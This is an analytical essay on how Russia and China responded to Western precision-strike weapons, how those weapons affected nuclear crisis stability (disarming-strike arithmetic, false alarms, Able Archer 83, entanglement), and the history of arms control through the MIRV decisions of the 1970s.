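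The Norwegian scholar Kristin Ven Bruusgaard argued in 2021 that Russia relies less on nuclear weapons as it gains confidence in its conventional ones. The dates mostly fit her argument. Russia restored its satellite navigation system, GLONASS, to full strength in 2011. Its 2014 doctrine introduced the idea of non-nuclear deterrence, and in October 2015 its ships in the Caspian Sea fired 26 cruise missiles at targets in Syria about 1,500 kilometres away. In November 2024, after heavy losses in Ukraine, Russia again widened the conditions under which it might use nuclear weapons, to include conventional attacks that critically threaten its sovereignty or territory. But Moscow was also trying to discourage Western governments from letting Ukraine fire long-range missiles into Russia, and a published doctrine is weak evidence of what leaders would do in a war.

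Adamsky describes Russian military theory after 1991 as still advanced, although the country lacked the means to put it into practice. The invasion of Ukraine in 2022 showed that this gap partly remained. Russia fired more than a thousand missiles in the first weeks but did not destroy Ukraine's air force or air defences, largely because it was slow to find and strike moving targets. It did better later, when its units paired reconnaissance drones with artillery and cheap attack drones to form a kind of reconnaissance-strike complex, at shorter ranges than Ogarkov had in mind.

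### China after the Gulf War

In 1991 China, like Iraq, had a large army with mostly old equipment, much of it based on Soviet designs. The speed of Iraq's defeat alarmed Chinese commanders.

In *Active Defense* (2019), a history of Chinese military strategy, the political scientist M. Taylor Fravel counts the strategic guidelines of January 1993 as one of three major changes since 1949. Such guidelines are the Communist Party's basic instructions on what kind of war the armed forces should prepare for. For years the main concern had been a Soviet invasion, but the 1993 guidelines focused on local wars "under high-technology conditions", above all over Taiwan. Fravel argues that China makes such changes when a foreign war reveals a new way of fighting and the party's leaders are united enough to leave strategy to senior officers. The leaders were still divided in 1991 after the killings around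 Tiananmen Square two years earlier, which helps to explain why the new guidelines did not immediately follow the Gulf War.

China had few weapons suited to the war it now had in mind. When it fired missiles into the sea near Taiwan in 1995 and 1996, the United States sent two aircraft carrier groups to the area, and China had no good way to threaten them.

On 7 May 1999, during the Kosovo war, an American bomber dropped five satellite-guided bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three Chinese journalists. The US government said it had meant to hit a Yugoslav arms agency but had the wrong location for it. The bombs hit where the crew aimed them, so greater accuracy would not have prevented the strike. Chinese leaders did not accept the US explanation and sped up work on weapons that could deter the United States.

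In *Under the Nuclear Shadow* (2025), Fiona Cunningham argues that crises with the United States, including the Belgrade bombing, convinced China's leaders that they lacked leverage in a limited war. A threat to use nuclear weapons first would be hard to believe in a war over Taiwan and would break a promise China made in 1964. Building forces capable of outright victory would take decades. China chose precise conventional missiles, anti-satellite weapons and cyber attacks because they offered credible leverage sooner, an approach Cunningham calls "strategic substitution". China and Russia had similar weaknesses in the 1990s, and her argument helps to explain why only Russia relied mainly on nuclear threats in response.

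### Missiles for bases, ships and satellites

American officials call the result anti-access/area denial (A2/AD), meaning missiles, air defences and other forces that keep an opponent out of a region or limit its freedom there. In Manea's *Interview with Ylli Bajraktari* (2025), Bajraktari, who worked for Robert Work during the third offset, says that after 1991 American commanders expected to spend months building up forces at safe bases near the enemy, to control the air, sea and space, and to direct everything through a central network. He says China and Russia worked against each of these assumptions, creating the problem that the third offset tried to solve.

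Chinese ballistic and cruise missiles can strike airfields and ports in Japan, and the DF-26, which China first showed in 2015, can reach the American bases on Guam. An enemy that can destroy runways and fuel does not need to defeat American aircraft in the air. In January 2007 China also destroyed one of its own old weather satellites with a missile, showing that it could attack at least some of the satellites that American forces relied on for information.

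A ship is much harder to hit than a runway because it moves. The DF-21D, a ballistic missile for use against aircraft carriers, takes roughly 12 minutes to fly its full range of about 1,500 kilometres. A carrier moving at 30 knots covers about 11 kilometres in that time. China therefore needs satellites, radars or aircraft to find the ship, a network to pass on its position quickly, and a sensor in the warhead to correct the final dive. Assault Breaker had to complete much the same steps against tanks. China copied precision strike to counter it, and so became dependent on sensors and networks too.

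China has never used these weapons in a war, and it has removed many senior officers for corruption, which raises doubts about how well some of the weapons would work. But American planners could not safely assume that the weapons would fail.

China could build the precision-strike systems that the Soviet Union had mostly only described, partly because it had joined the world economy. *Strategic Competition for Emerging Military Technologies* (Raska, 2020) describes a Chinese policy of absorbing foreign knowledge through open sources, joint research, students returning from abroad and industrial espionage. The military could also draw on civilian industries with ties to foreign companies and laboratories. Raska found that China still lagged behind the West in engines, navigation systems and defence electronics. However, China did not have to lead in every technology, because it was preparing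 to fight close to home against an opponent that had to cross an ocean.

China's response to precision strike began with keeping American forces away from Taiwan and now includes weapons that can threaten the United States itself. According to the Pentagon's December 2025 report to Congress, China's military currently focuses on the First Island Chain, which runs from Japan to the Malay Peninsula (preface, in Small Wars Journal, *Report to Congress on Military and Security Developments*, 2025). But the report also lists conventional long-range strike, cyber and space weapons among those "able to directly threaten Americans' security" (as quoted by The Washington Times, 2025).

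There is no sign that this competition has strained China as Andrew Marshall hoped to strain the Soviet Union. CBS News' *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says* cites a Washington consultancy's estimate that China now spends more on military equipment each year than the United States does. Such comparisons depend heavily on how analysts convert Chinese prices into dollars.

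### China's nuclear expansion

China kept a small nuclear arsenal while it built these missiles, but the arsenal has since grown. *China's Nuclear Buildup* (Zhang, 2026) puts it at about 290 warheads in 2019 and 620 today. The 620 figure comes from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), whose June figures Choi (2026) reports in *China's nuclear stockpile growing as disarmament era ends*. In *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) estimate about 600, with more in production. The two estimates are not independent, because Kristensen and Korda also work on SIPRI's.

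The Pentagon report puts China's stockpile in the low 600s through 2024 and still projects more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. Production had slowed from the roughly 100 warheads a year that China had added since 2020, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). Going from 620 warheads in 2026 to 1,000 in 2030 would take about 95 a year, so China would have to return to roughly its earlier pace to meet the forecast.

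Since 2020 China has also built some 320 silos for solid-fuel intercontinental missiles in three desert fields. The Pentagon says more than 100 of them probably contain missiles. Korda writes in *The Pentagon's (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report* (2026) that his team had not found enough evidence in satellite images to confirm this, though the Pentagon may have other sources.

Zhang thinks China is mainly trying to make sure it can retaliate. Drawing on Chinese-language sources, he argues that its leaders have always sized the force against their main adversary. In the 1980s that was the Soviet Union, and China stopped building once it could strike back at Soviet cities. Very few of its missiles could reach the United States. After 2011 Beijing came to see the United States as its main adversary, and it decided how large the new force would be during Xi Jinping's military reforms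 of 2015–16.

A small nuclear force is vulnerable to counterforce attacks combined with missile defences. If China had 20 intercontinental missiles and an attacker destroyed 90 per cent of them, two would be left, and American interceptors might stop both. If it had 300, 30 would be left. Precision strike adds to this problem because an American president might be readier to use conventional weapons than nuclear ones against Chinese missile bases. Cunningham and Fravel reported in 2015 that Chinese strategists worried about American long-range conventional weapons as well as missile defences. Part of China's nuclear expansion may therefore be a late response to the second offset.

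Some American officials and analysts think China may instead be seeking parity with the United States, preparing to coerce its neighbours, or building a force for limited nuclear war. China denies all of this. In a November 2025 white paper, it repeated that it keeps its nuclear forces at the minimum level its security requires.

The evidence for parity is weak so far. The United States has a stockpile of about 3,700 warheads, and China would still be far behind with 1,000. The silos fit Zhang's explanation fairly well, since an attacker aiming two warheads at each would need 640. But silos are easy to find, so China would have to absorb those losses or launch before the warheads arrived. It is working on the second option. According to the Pentagon, Chinese satellites can reportedly detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre within three to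 four minutes.

The need to retaliate explains other parts of China's nuclear programme less well. The Pentagon believes China is probably seeking warheads with a yield below 10 kilotons, and it considers the DF-26 and a new air-launched missile accurate enough to deliver them. A country does not need small, precise nuclear weapons to threaten cities in return for an attack. They make more sense if China wants to respond in kind to limited nuclear use, or to have the option of using them first.

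A larger force could also serve an offensive purpose without any change in nuclear doctrine. The more certain China is that it can retaliate, the less it has to fear American nuclear threats in a war over Taiwan. Outsiders cannot distinguish this aim from simple deterrence by counting missiles. Zhang's Chinese sources have reason to describe the force as defensive, and the Pentagon has reason to prepare for the worst. On current evidence, the best explanation of why the expansion began is that China feared its old force would not survive an attack, but it is less certain that this fear indicates how China would use the larger force.

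### How long the responses took

The starting dates in the table below are approximate. The Soviet Union's is 1978, when its military intelligence warned that NATO might achieve a technological surprise. Most of the others are 1991, the year of the Gulf War and the end of the Soviet Union.

| Response | Start | Change in plans or doctrine | New forces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet manoeuvre groups | 1978 | 1981 (3 years) | Mostly existing units |
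| Soviet reconnaissance-strike complex | 1978 | Exercises in 1983–84 (5–6 years) | Never fielded on a large scale |
| Russian nuclear threats | 1991 | 1993 (2 years) | Existing weapons |
| Russian long-range precision missiles | 1991 | 2014 (23 years) | Used in Syria in 2015 (24 years) |
| Chinese anti-satellite missile | 1991 | 1993 (2 years) | Successful test in 2007 (16 years) |
| Chinese anti-ship ballistic missile | 1991 | 1993 (2 years) | In service around 2010 (19 years) |
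| Chinese nuclear expansion | After 2011 | 2015–16 (about 4 years) | Silos from 2020 (about 9 years) |

Work's estimate that precision weapons gave the United States a lead of 30 to 40 years is somewhat generous. China's anti-ship missile entered service 28 years after submunitions hit the tanks at White Sands, but only 19 years after the Gulf War demonstrated what guided weapons could do. Rivals needed about two decades to build comparable weapons, but the Soviet Union and Russia each took only two or three years to change how they would use their existing forces.

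## How the two offsets changed the risk of war in a crisis

The Soviet Union planned to use armoured divisions to attack NATO's precision and nuclear weapons early in a war, which gave NATO commanders a reason to use those weapons before they lost them. An offset can therefore make a crisis more dangerous even while it makes an invasion less attractive.

A military advantage can lead the stronger side to hope it can disarm the other, or make the weaker side fear being disarmed. It can also leave leaders too little time to check a warning, push them to authorize commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons, and bring conventional military operations dangerously close to nuclear forces.

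### The arithmetic of a disarming strike

Suppose a country has 100 nuclear launchers with one missile each, and an attacker destroys each launcher with probability 0.9. Ten survive on average, and the chance that none survives is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. If the attacker raises the probability to 0.99, one launcher survives on average, and the chance that none survives rises to 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. To have a 90 per cent chance of destroying all 100, the attacker must destroy each one with a probability of about 0.999.

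This assumes that each failure is independent. In practice a single flaw, such as a faulty fuse design or an error in the attacker's maps, can save many launchers at once. In the extreme case, there is a 99 per cent chance that the whole attack works and a 1 per cent chance that a shared flaw saves all 100 launchers. The average number of survivors is still one, but the chance that any survive falls from 63 per cent to 1 per cent.

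In a milder case, there is a 90 per cent chance that the attack goes as planned, in which case each launcher has a 0.999 probability of being destroyed. There is a 10 per cent chance that a flaw lowers that probability to 0.909. On average, one launcher again survives. The chance that at least one survives is 19 per cent, and if the flaw is present, about nine survive.

Correlated errors make complete success more likely but failure much worse. An attacker cannot measure these correlations well in peacetime, because testing missiles one at a time does not show what happens when hundreds fly together. The defender has a similar problem, since one discovery about how to track submarines might expose a whole fleet, which is a good reason to keep more than one kind of nuclear force.

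Few leaders would accept even a 1 per cent chance of nuclear retaliation to win an ordinary dispute, but a leader who thinks the enemy may be about to attack might strike first to limit the damage. If an enemy attack would land 100 missiles, and striking first would leave the enemy ten to fire back, then striking first means fewer hits on average once the chance of an enemy attack exceeds 10 per cent. If only one missile would survive, the threshold falls to 1 per cent. The enemy can make the same calculation, which gives each side a further reason to fear the other. The economist Thomas Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

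However, harm is not proportional to the number of missiles. If ten missiles would do half as much harm as a hundred, the threshold rises from 10 per cent to 50 per cent.

### Vulnerable bombers and early missiles

In the 1950s, American bombers were based at a limited number of airfields, many of them overseas. The first Soviet ICBMs stood on exposed launch pads, and crews needed hours to prepare them for launch.

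General Curtis LeMay, the head of Strategic Air Command, planned to win a war by destroying the Soviet ability to deliver nuclear weapons. *A Short Documentary History of U.S. Nuclear Posture during the Cold War* (Burr, 2020) describes a speech in which he called for immediate attacks on 954 targets, including bomber bases, command centres and weapons stores. Although American planners assumed that the Soviet Union would start the war, LeMay's plan would work best against bombers still on the ground. This gave American commanders a reason to strike first and Soviet commanders a reason to hurry too.

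The United States came closest to considering such an attack during the Berlin crisis of 1961. Carl Kaysen, a White House aide, worked out how a small force of bombers might destroy the few Soviet weapons that could reach the United States. Kennedy asked the military about a surprise attack but never adopted the idea. His restraint when the American advantage was close to its peak suggests that the possibility of a few Soviet weapons surviving was a strong deterrent.

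Submarines did most to reduce the danger on the American side. A Navy study that Burr summarizes concluded that a nuclear-powered submarine was the only missile launcher with "assurance of survival when deployed in small numbers". The first Polaris submarine went on patrol in 1960, and Minuteman missiles in underground silos followed in 1962. Soviet forces were still vulnerable during the crises over Berlin and Cuba.

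### Warning time and advance authority

In the late 1940s the Strategic Air Command (SAC) expected to have 45 days to prepare for war, but by the early 1960s it had 15 minutes, according to a history written for the Pentagon, *The Evolution of U.S. Strategic Command and Control and Warning, 1945-1972* (Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, 1975). The United States had almost finished a chain of radars across the Arctic to warn of bombers when the ICBM made it largely obsolete. SAC put a growing share of its bombers on 15-minute alert, which made them harder to destroy but gave everyone less time to think.

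Even if the bombers and missiles survived, someone had to order their use. Wainstein and colleagues report that, by the early 1970s, almost every part of the American command system was vulnerable. Warning and command centres were tempting targets because a well-planned Soviet attack on them might have made retaliation impossible.

One solution was to let commanders act without the president. In the mid-1950s, Eisenhower first approved instructions for nuclear air-defence weapons over American territory (National Security Archive). In 1959 he approved broader instructions that let the heads of SAC and of American forces in Europe and the Atlantic, among others, retaliate on their own authority if a nuclear attack hit the United States and nobody could reach the president (National Security Archive). An aide showed Kennedy the arrangements the day before his inauguration. They stayed secret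 until the 1990s, when the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998) made them public.

Giving officers advance authority to use nuclear weapons reduces the benefit of killing the president, so it can discourage a surprise attack. But it increases the number of people who could start a nuclear war by mistake. That risk was greatest where officers had to decide fastest, as in air defence. American plans for stopping Soviet bombers relied on thousands of nuclear air-defence weapons, and a crew that waited for confirmation might have let a bomber through.

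Presidents disliked giving this authority away. Engineers developed electronic locks, called permissive action links, to prevent anyone from arming a weapon without permission. The locks made unauthorized use harder but could not stop an authorized commander from acting on a false report.

### False alarms

On 9 November 1979, American warning computers falsely reported a large Soviet missile attack, apparently because of a routine computer test (National Security Archive, *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*). Kimball (2019) counts three more malfunctions over the following months. After one of them, on 6 June 1980, some Strategic Air Command bomber crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines (White House, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack*, 1980).

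Defence secretary Harold Brown told Jimmy Carter that the automated parts of the warning system would sometimes mislead, but nobody would take an irreversible step on ambiguous computer data alone (Time). The record supports him, since officers checked other sensors and found no missiles, but these false alarms came when few people expected a war.

The same alarm would be more believable in a crisis. Suppose a warning system gives a false alarm on one day in 100 and never misses a real attack. If the chance of an attack on a given day is one in a million, only about one alarm in 10,000 is real. If a crisis raises that chance to one in 100, about half of all alarms are real. An officer who was right to dismiss the alarms before the crisis can no longer safely do so, even though the system is just as reliable.

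The Soviet Union had a similar scare on 26 September 1983, when its new warning satellites reported a mass launch of American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, judged it a false alarm, and the General Staff accepted this straight away. Miles, in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, takes this as evidence that Soviet commanders did not expect an attack. The evidence is fairly good, but the incident also shows how much depended on one officer's judgement.

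### Able Archer 83

By then Soviet leaders had new reasons to worry about a disarming attack. The United States was developing two very accurate long-range nuclear missiles, the MX and the submarine-launched Trident D-5, and was about to send Pershing II missiles to West Germany. Ronald Reagan had also announced a plan for missile defences. Miles found that Warsaw Pact officials feared these missiles and defences together would eventually leave the Soviet Union unable to retaliate.

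The Pershing II was a nuclear missile, unlike the weapons of the second offset, but it benefited from similar advances in guidance. A CIA paper published by the National Security Archive in 2025 concluded that the missile gave Moscow an additional incentive to strike first if Soviet leaders thought NATO was about to use nuclear weapons.

In November 1983 NATO held its annual Able Archer exercise, in which headquarters practised moving from conventional to nuclear war. That year's exercise, Able Archer 83, used new message formats and simulated a step-by-step rise in alert. Some American aircraft taxied out of their hangars with realistic dummy warheads.

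Soviet forces responded unusually strongly. *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015) describes a 1990 report by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, which had access to American intelligence files. The board reported that the Soviet Union had flown more than 36 intelligence missions and grounded most other flights from 4 to 10 November 1983, and that helicopters had carried nuclear weapons from storage to combat units. It concluded that the United States might have put relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger".

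Miles thinks the danger is largely a myth. Warsaw Pact intelligence services knew the exercise's script in advance, and Soviet officers listened to NATO's nuclear communications and believed they would recognize a real order. The Soviet alert ended on 9 November, the day the exercise moved to nuclear use, when frightened commanders would have been unlikely to relax. The Politburo discussed only domestic business when it met on 15 November. General Danilevich of the General Staff remembered great tension in 1983 but no "war scare".

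Neither side of the debate has the evidence it needs. The board interviewed more than 75 American and British officials, who could describe what the Soviets did but not what they were thinking. The claim that Moscow feared an imminent attack relies heavily on Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer spying for Britain, who remembered a telegram that nobody has found. Miles uses East European archives and the recollections of Soviet officials, who may be reluctant to admit that they panicked. Jones (2017), in *Able Archer 83 less frightening than many have claimed*, points out that the declassified version of the board's report still leaves out many of the Soviet preparations.

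Most likely, Soviet leaders did not expect an attack that week, but some of their air units were preparing for one. This is less alarming than the popular story, but a dangerous chain of reactions was still possible. General Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Force in Europe, saw signs of the Soviet alert and advised against raising the alert level of American forces. He later asked what might have happened if those forces had begun to prepare as well. The CIA, which had played down the scare in 1984, conceded that another officer in his position might have recommended a precautionary alert, with "serious escalatory consequences".

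Able Archer provides little evidence about the effect of conventional precision weapons, because it was a rehearsal for nuclear war. The missiles that most worried Soviet leaders were also not yet in service. The older Pershings in West Germany had a range of at most 740 kilometres and could not reach Moscow.

### Entanglement

Conventional weapons can create a similar danger through entanglement, the overlap of nuclear and non-nuclear forces, sensors or command systems. An attack on one then threatens the other. The political scientist Barry Posen described the problem in *Inadvertent Escalation* (1991), which the Atlantic Council (2021) lists among the most important works on the subject. In the 1980s, for example, the US Navy planned to hunt Soviet missile submarines during a conventional war. The Soviet Union could have lost part of its ability to retaliate before anyone had used a nuclear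 weapon.

Acton (2018), in *Escalation Through Entanglement*, is more concerned with satellites, radars and communications systems that serve both nuclear and conventional war. American early-warning satellites detect nuclear missiles and also help defences in Europe stop conventional ones. In Ploughshares' *Why the Next Shooting War Could Go Nuclear*, he explains that Russia might attack the satellites to get its conventional missiles past those defences, and Washington might think Russia was preparing for nuclear war.

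Acton calls this "misinterpreted warning" and distinguishes it from ordinary crisis instability. He also describes a "damage-limitation window". A country that plans to destroy enemy nuclear weapons before the enemy can fire them needs working sensors and command systems. If it expects to lose these systems soon, it may act before that happens.

New precision weapons can make entanglement worse. Early-warning satellites are probably the best existing way to detect the launch of long-range hypersonic gliders. Acton (2019), in *For Better or for Worse*, points out that if the United States deploys gliders with conventional warheads, the satellites Russia uses to warn of nuclear attack will also become useful in a conventional war, and the United States will have a new reason to attack them.

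Talmadge (2017) applies the argument to China in *Would China Go Nuclear?* American attacks on missiles, submarines and command posts might damage Chinese nuclear forces even if Washington wanted only to win the conventional war. Chinese leaders could not be sure that this was Washington's only aim, and might see a small nuclear strike as their least bad option.

Dennis Blair, a former commander of American forces in the Pacific, replied in Arcanum's *Would China Go Nuclear?* (2018) that both countries have a very high threshold for nuclear use. Cunningham and Fravel offer some support for this in *Dangerous Confidence?* (2019), where they found that Chinese strategists doubt anyone could control a nuclear war once it had begun. That doubt should discourage even limited use. But these strategists are also confident that a conventional war would stay conventional, and may therefore take too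 little care to prevent nuclear escalation.

Nobody can test these arguments directly, because the United States has never fought a large conventional war with China or Russia since they acquired nuclear weapons. The war in Ukraine offers partial evidence. Ukrainian drones struck Russian early-warning radars in May 2024 and destroyed several bombers of types that can carry nuclear weapons in June 2025. Russia did not use nuclear weapons in reply, which suggests that such attacks do not automatically lead to escalation. But Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Moscow had no reason to think it was preparing a nuclear attack. The same strikes by American forces would have alarmed Moscow far more.

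### Are nuclear forces becoming easier to destroy?

Countries protect nuclear weapons mainly by hardening them, for instance in concrete silos, or by hiding them. The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argue that accurate weapons have undermined hardening and better sensors have undermined hiding. In *The New Era of Counterforce*, Lieber calls protecting an arsenal "a far greater challenge than it was in the past".

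Silos become more vulnerable as warheads become more accurate. If a warhead must land within 200 metres of a silo to destroy it, one with a circular error probable (CEP) of 200 metres succeeds half the time. Two such warheads aimed at each of 100 silos leave 25 silos intact on average. With a CEP of 100 metres, each warhead succeeds 94 per cent of the time, and two per silo leave fewer than one of the 100 silos intact on average. To get the same improvement from larger explosions, the attacker would need warheads about eight times as powerful.

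Missiles on trucks are harder to hit because they can move. A truck moving at 30 kilometres an hour can travel 15 kilometres in the half hour an ICBM takes to arrive. If a warhead destroys an exposed truck within three kilometres, an attacker who knows only the truck's starting point needs at least 25 warheads to cover everywhere it could have gone. If the warheads arrive in ten minutes, the minimum falls to three. Continuous tracking, which AI may make easier, could reduce it further.

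Missile submarines are the most important exception. In *New Era or New Error?*, Snyder and Pelopidas (2019) object that Lieber and Press give no technically valid reason to think American submarines are vulnerable. The objection doesn't affect Lieber and Press's argument about silos and trucks, but a few hidden submarines are enough to retaliate. Acton believes the United States could not take away Russia's or China's second-strike capability now or in the foreseeable future.

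Others think that deterrence does not need a secure arsenal, because even a small chance of retaliation is enough. NIDS's *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change* describes this view as optimistic. The view is convincing for peacetime, when a leader can avoid all nuclear damage by doing nothing, but less convincing for a crisis, when a leader may believe that war is coming anyway and that striking first would save millions of lives.

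Fixed and poorly hidden forces have probably become easier to destroy, as Lieber and Press argue, but their critics are right that this does not make a disarming strike on a major nuclear power feasible. Crisis stability also depends on what leaders believe, however. China's new silos suggest that its leaders took the threat to their old force seriously, and Acton warns that American leaders might try to limit damage even when the attempt would almost certainly fail.

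In *The New Era of Nuclear Weapons, Deterrence, and Conflict* (2016), Lieber and Press make a second argument that does not depend on a successful disarming strike. They expect that stopping countries from using nuclear weapons during conventional wars will be much harder than most analysts think. A government losing such a war to a stronger enemy may see nuclear escalation as its only way out, much as NATO did in the 1950s. On this view, conventional superiority can increase the risk of nuclear use.

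### Did the offsets make Europe safer?

Defenders of the offsets can reply that a crisis is most dangerous when one side thinks it can win quickly. Nuclear weapons made invading Western Europe potentially suicidal. Precision weapons then gave NATO a better chance of stopping an invasion without using nuclear weapons in the first days. A border clash or a misread mobilization was therefore less likely to force a president to decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

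Some American nuclear commanders saw the same advantage. In the mid-1980s General Bennie Davis, then head of SAC, proposed developing highly accurate non-nuclear weapons to strengthen deterrence without relying more on nuclear ones. Burr has not found out whether the proposal had any effect. Acton makes a similar point about the Baltic states today, where NATO has so few troops that it might have to strike deep inside Russia to buy time for reinforcements. A larger force there would provoke Moscow but reduce the need for such strikes and for nuclear threats.

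Soviet planners came to expect a longer non-nuclear phase, though Danilevich credited this mainly to Soviet nuclear strength. The precision weapons also put new pressure on both sides to act early. NATO had to hit the Soviet second wave before it reached the front, and the Soviet Union had to destroy NATO's missiles and radar aircraft before NATO could use them against that wave.

Precision weapons probably made a war in Europe less likely to begin with nuclear strikes, but they increased the reward for striking first with conventional weapons. How much safer this made Europe depends on Soviet intentions. If Moscow was waiting for a chance to invade, a stronger conventional defence removed a serious danger. If it never meant to attack, the main risk was a war that neither side wanted, and weapons that had to be used early may have made such a war more likely.

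## What arms control limited and what it left out

Thomas Schelling, who described the reciprocal fear of surprise attack, thought arms control should aim above all to reduce that fear. In *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), he and Morton Halperin defined arms control as military cooperation between potential enemies to make war less likely, limit its violence and lower the cost of preparing for it. A good agreement could therefore leave the number of weapons unchanged or even increase it. Two countries with vulnerable bombers, for instance, might both be safer if each replaced them with a larger number of missiles hidden at sea.

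Countries that share this interest may still fail to agree, because one of them is usually ahead. Suppose one has 1,000 missiles and the other has 200. Under a freeze, the leader keeps its lead of 800, so the other country will refuse if it expects to catch up. Under an equal ceiling of 500, the leader has to scrap 500 missiles while its rival can build 300 more. If both have 1,000, a freeze sets an equal ceiling, and neither gives up a lead. This is the reasoning behind the common claim that countries limit weapons only at parity.

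The United States proposed a nuclear freeze in 1964, when it was far ahead of the Soviet Union. Kieninger (2016), in *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*, a history based on American archives, reports that the Soviet Union rejected the proposal because it was behind, and that Soviet leaders wanted to reach parity before negotiating.

### The test ban of 1963

The first important nuclear treaty came while the American lead was still large. In August 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Each could detect such tests from outside the others' territory, mainly by sampling the air for radioactive dust, so the treaty needed no inspectors. Underground tests were hard to tell from earthquakes, so the United States wanted at least seven inspections a year to check suspicious tremors.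 Nikita Khrushchev offered three, and the treaty left underground testing legal.

The United States gave up little by accepting the test ban. *What History Can Teach* (Cameron, 2020) describes how Robert McNamara told the Senate that the ban might increase American superiority, because the United States was better at testing underground. The Soviet Union had carried out only two underground tests by then. John F. Kennedy had also come to see that a first strike could not meaningfully limit the damage from Soviet retaliation, so he had less reason to protect the American lead.

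Moscow accepted the treaty largely because of West Germany. A country that promised not to test in the atmosphere would find it much harder to develop a first bomb, and the prospect of a German bomb had worried Soviet leaders throughout the Berlin crises. The superpowers thus had a common interest in restricting other countries. The treaty limited their own programs much less, and each carried out more tests after it than before.

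### SALT I and the ABM Treaty

Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements in Moscow in May 1972, after two and a half years of Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty allowed each country two sites for missile interceptors, one to defend its capital and one to defend a missile field. The other agreement, usually called SALT I, froze the number of intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) launchers for five years, at 1,054 for the United States and about 1,600 for the Soviet Union. It also capped submarine missile launchers at 710 for the United States and 950 for the Soviet Union.

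The Soviet Union had more missiles and was building them faster, while the United States had more warheads and better missile-defence technology. Nixon gave up a nationwide defence, and Brezhnev stopped adding ICBM silos. But Nixon probably would not have got the nationwide defence built anyway. The Senate had approved his Safeguard system by a single vote in 1969, and officials conceded in a *Special SALT Brief* (1972) that they could not get the full version through Congress "under any circumstances".

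Both countries checked compliance with satellites, and each promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide weapons from them. This worked well for large objects. In 1983 American satellites found a big radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the ABM Treaty did not allow one, and in 1989 the Soviet government admitted the violation. Satellites could count silos but not the warheads inside them, which made it easy to leave warheads out of the agreements.

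### The MIRV case

In January 1965, Lyndon Johnson had authorized American work on MIRVs, which put several warheads on one missile, each with a separate target. The usual justification was that they could overwhelm Soviet missile defences. According to a classified 1976 history described in the National Security Archive's *Multiple Independently Targetable Reentry Vehicles (MIRVs)*, planners also expected "enhancement of a first-strike capability".

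The United States first tested MIRVs on 16 August 1968. Radars and satellites could observe the tests, but once a missile was in its silo, outsiders could not tell how many warheads it carried. A ban without inspectors therefore had to come before either side finished testing. By June 1969 the United States had conducted seven tests and planned 21 more in the following year.

Gerard Smith, Nixon's chief arms negotiator, proposed that both countries "stop where we are", with no MIRVs and no missile defences. His agency calculated that the Soviet Union could one day aim 3,200 warheads at America's Minuteman silos by putting eight on each of 400 large SS-9 missiles. He warned that leaving some weapons unrestricted would "divert the arms race into the permitted channels". The State Department agreed. Spiers (1970), in *Preferred Limitations in SALT*, advised that a MIRV ban and very low levels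 of missile defence would serve American security best.

Nixon told his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, that MIRVs were the one issue on which he wanted to "hold the line". Kissinger later gave his own reasons in a 1983 essay for Time, *A New Approach to Arms Control*. Moscow was adding missiles quickly, MIRVs were the only funded American programme that could counter them, and he had doubted that Soviet warheads would soon be accurate enough to threaten American silos. These were serious reasons for keeping a lead, but they depended on the lead lasting.

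Congress wanted a ban on MIRVs, so in April 1970 the White House offered one that it expected Moscow to reject. The proposal would have banned testing and deployment but not production, and it required on-site inspections, which the Soviet Union considered too intrusive. Moscow responded by proposing a ban on production and deployment that allowed testing, so that it could catch up. Nobody could have verified compliance with the Soviet version. In *Why MIRV?*, the arms control analyst Michael Krepon quotes Smith's description of the two proposals as an "ingenious and disingenuous MIRV mismatch".

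In June 1972 Kissinger assured senators that the United States would keep its lead in warheads even if the Soviet Union deployed MIRVs. The Soviet Union began testing them in the summer of 1973 and deploying them in 1974. It was soon adding about 500 ICBM warheads a year.

Kissinger had changed his mind before those tests began. In March 1973 he told a colleague that equally good MIRVs on both sides would make it "a first strike world again". That May he asked Brezhnev to stop testing MIRVs on land-based missiles while the United States kept its own, and Brezhnev refused. Kissinger privately said the American position was so cynical that it embarrassed him. At Vladivostok in November 1974, Brezhnev and Gerald Ford agreed that each side could put MIRVs on 1,320 launchers, which allowed most of what both wanted to build.

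The danger came from the ratio of warheads to silos. The Soviet Union needed 2,108 warheads to aim two at each of 1,054 American silos. Its entire force of about 1,600 ICBMs could not deliver that many with one warhead per missile. With eight per missile, 264 missiles were enough, leaving more than 1,300 in reserve. MIRVs also suited the Soviet Union's big missiles better than the Minuteman III, which carried only three warheads. The United States had kept open a competition in which the Soviet Union had the better starting position on land.

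However, Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, argues that American silos were less vulnerable in the 1970s than many American officials believed. Even if the silos had been vulnerable, American submarines and bombers could have destroyed more than 70 per cent of the Soviet economy by value. Fear for the silos still helped persuade the United States to develop the MX missile, which threatened Soviet silos.

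Nobody can know whether Moscow would have accepted a real ban in 1969, because Nixon did not let Smith propose one. Soviet engineers had started their own MIRV programme, and a country behind in testing has good reason to want a few more tests. But under a ban, the United States would have given up a lead of only about four years. Kissinger said later, "I wish I had thought through the implications of a MIRVed world." Krepon, in Arms Control Wonk (2016), thinks this is too kind to Kissinger. He says everyone involved knew that warhead numbers would rise and silos would become vulnerable, and Smith's 1969 calculation supports him.

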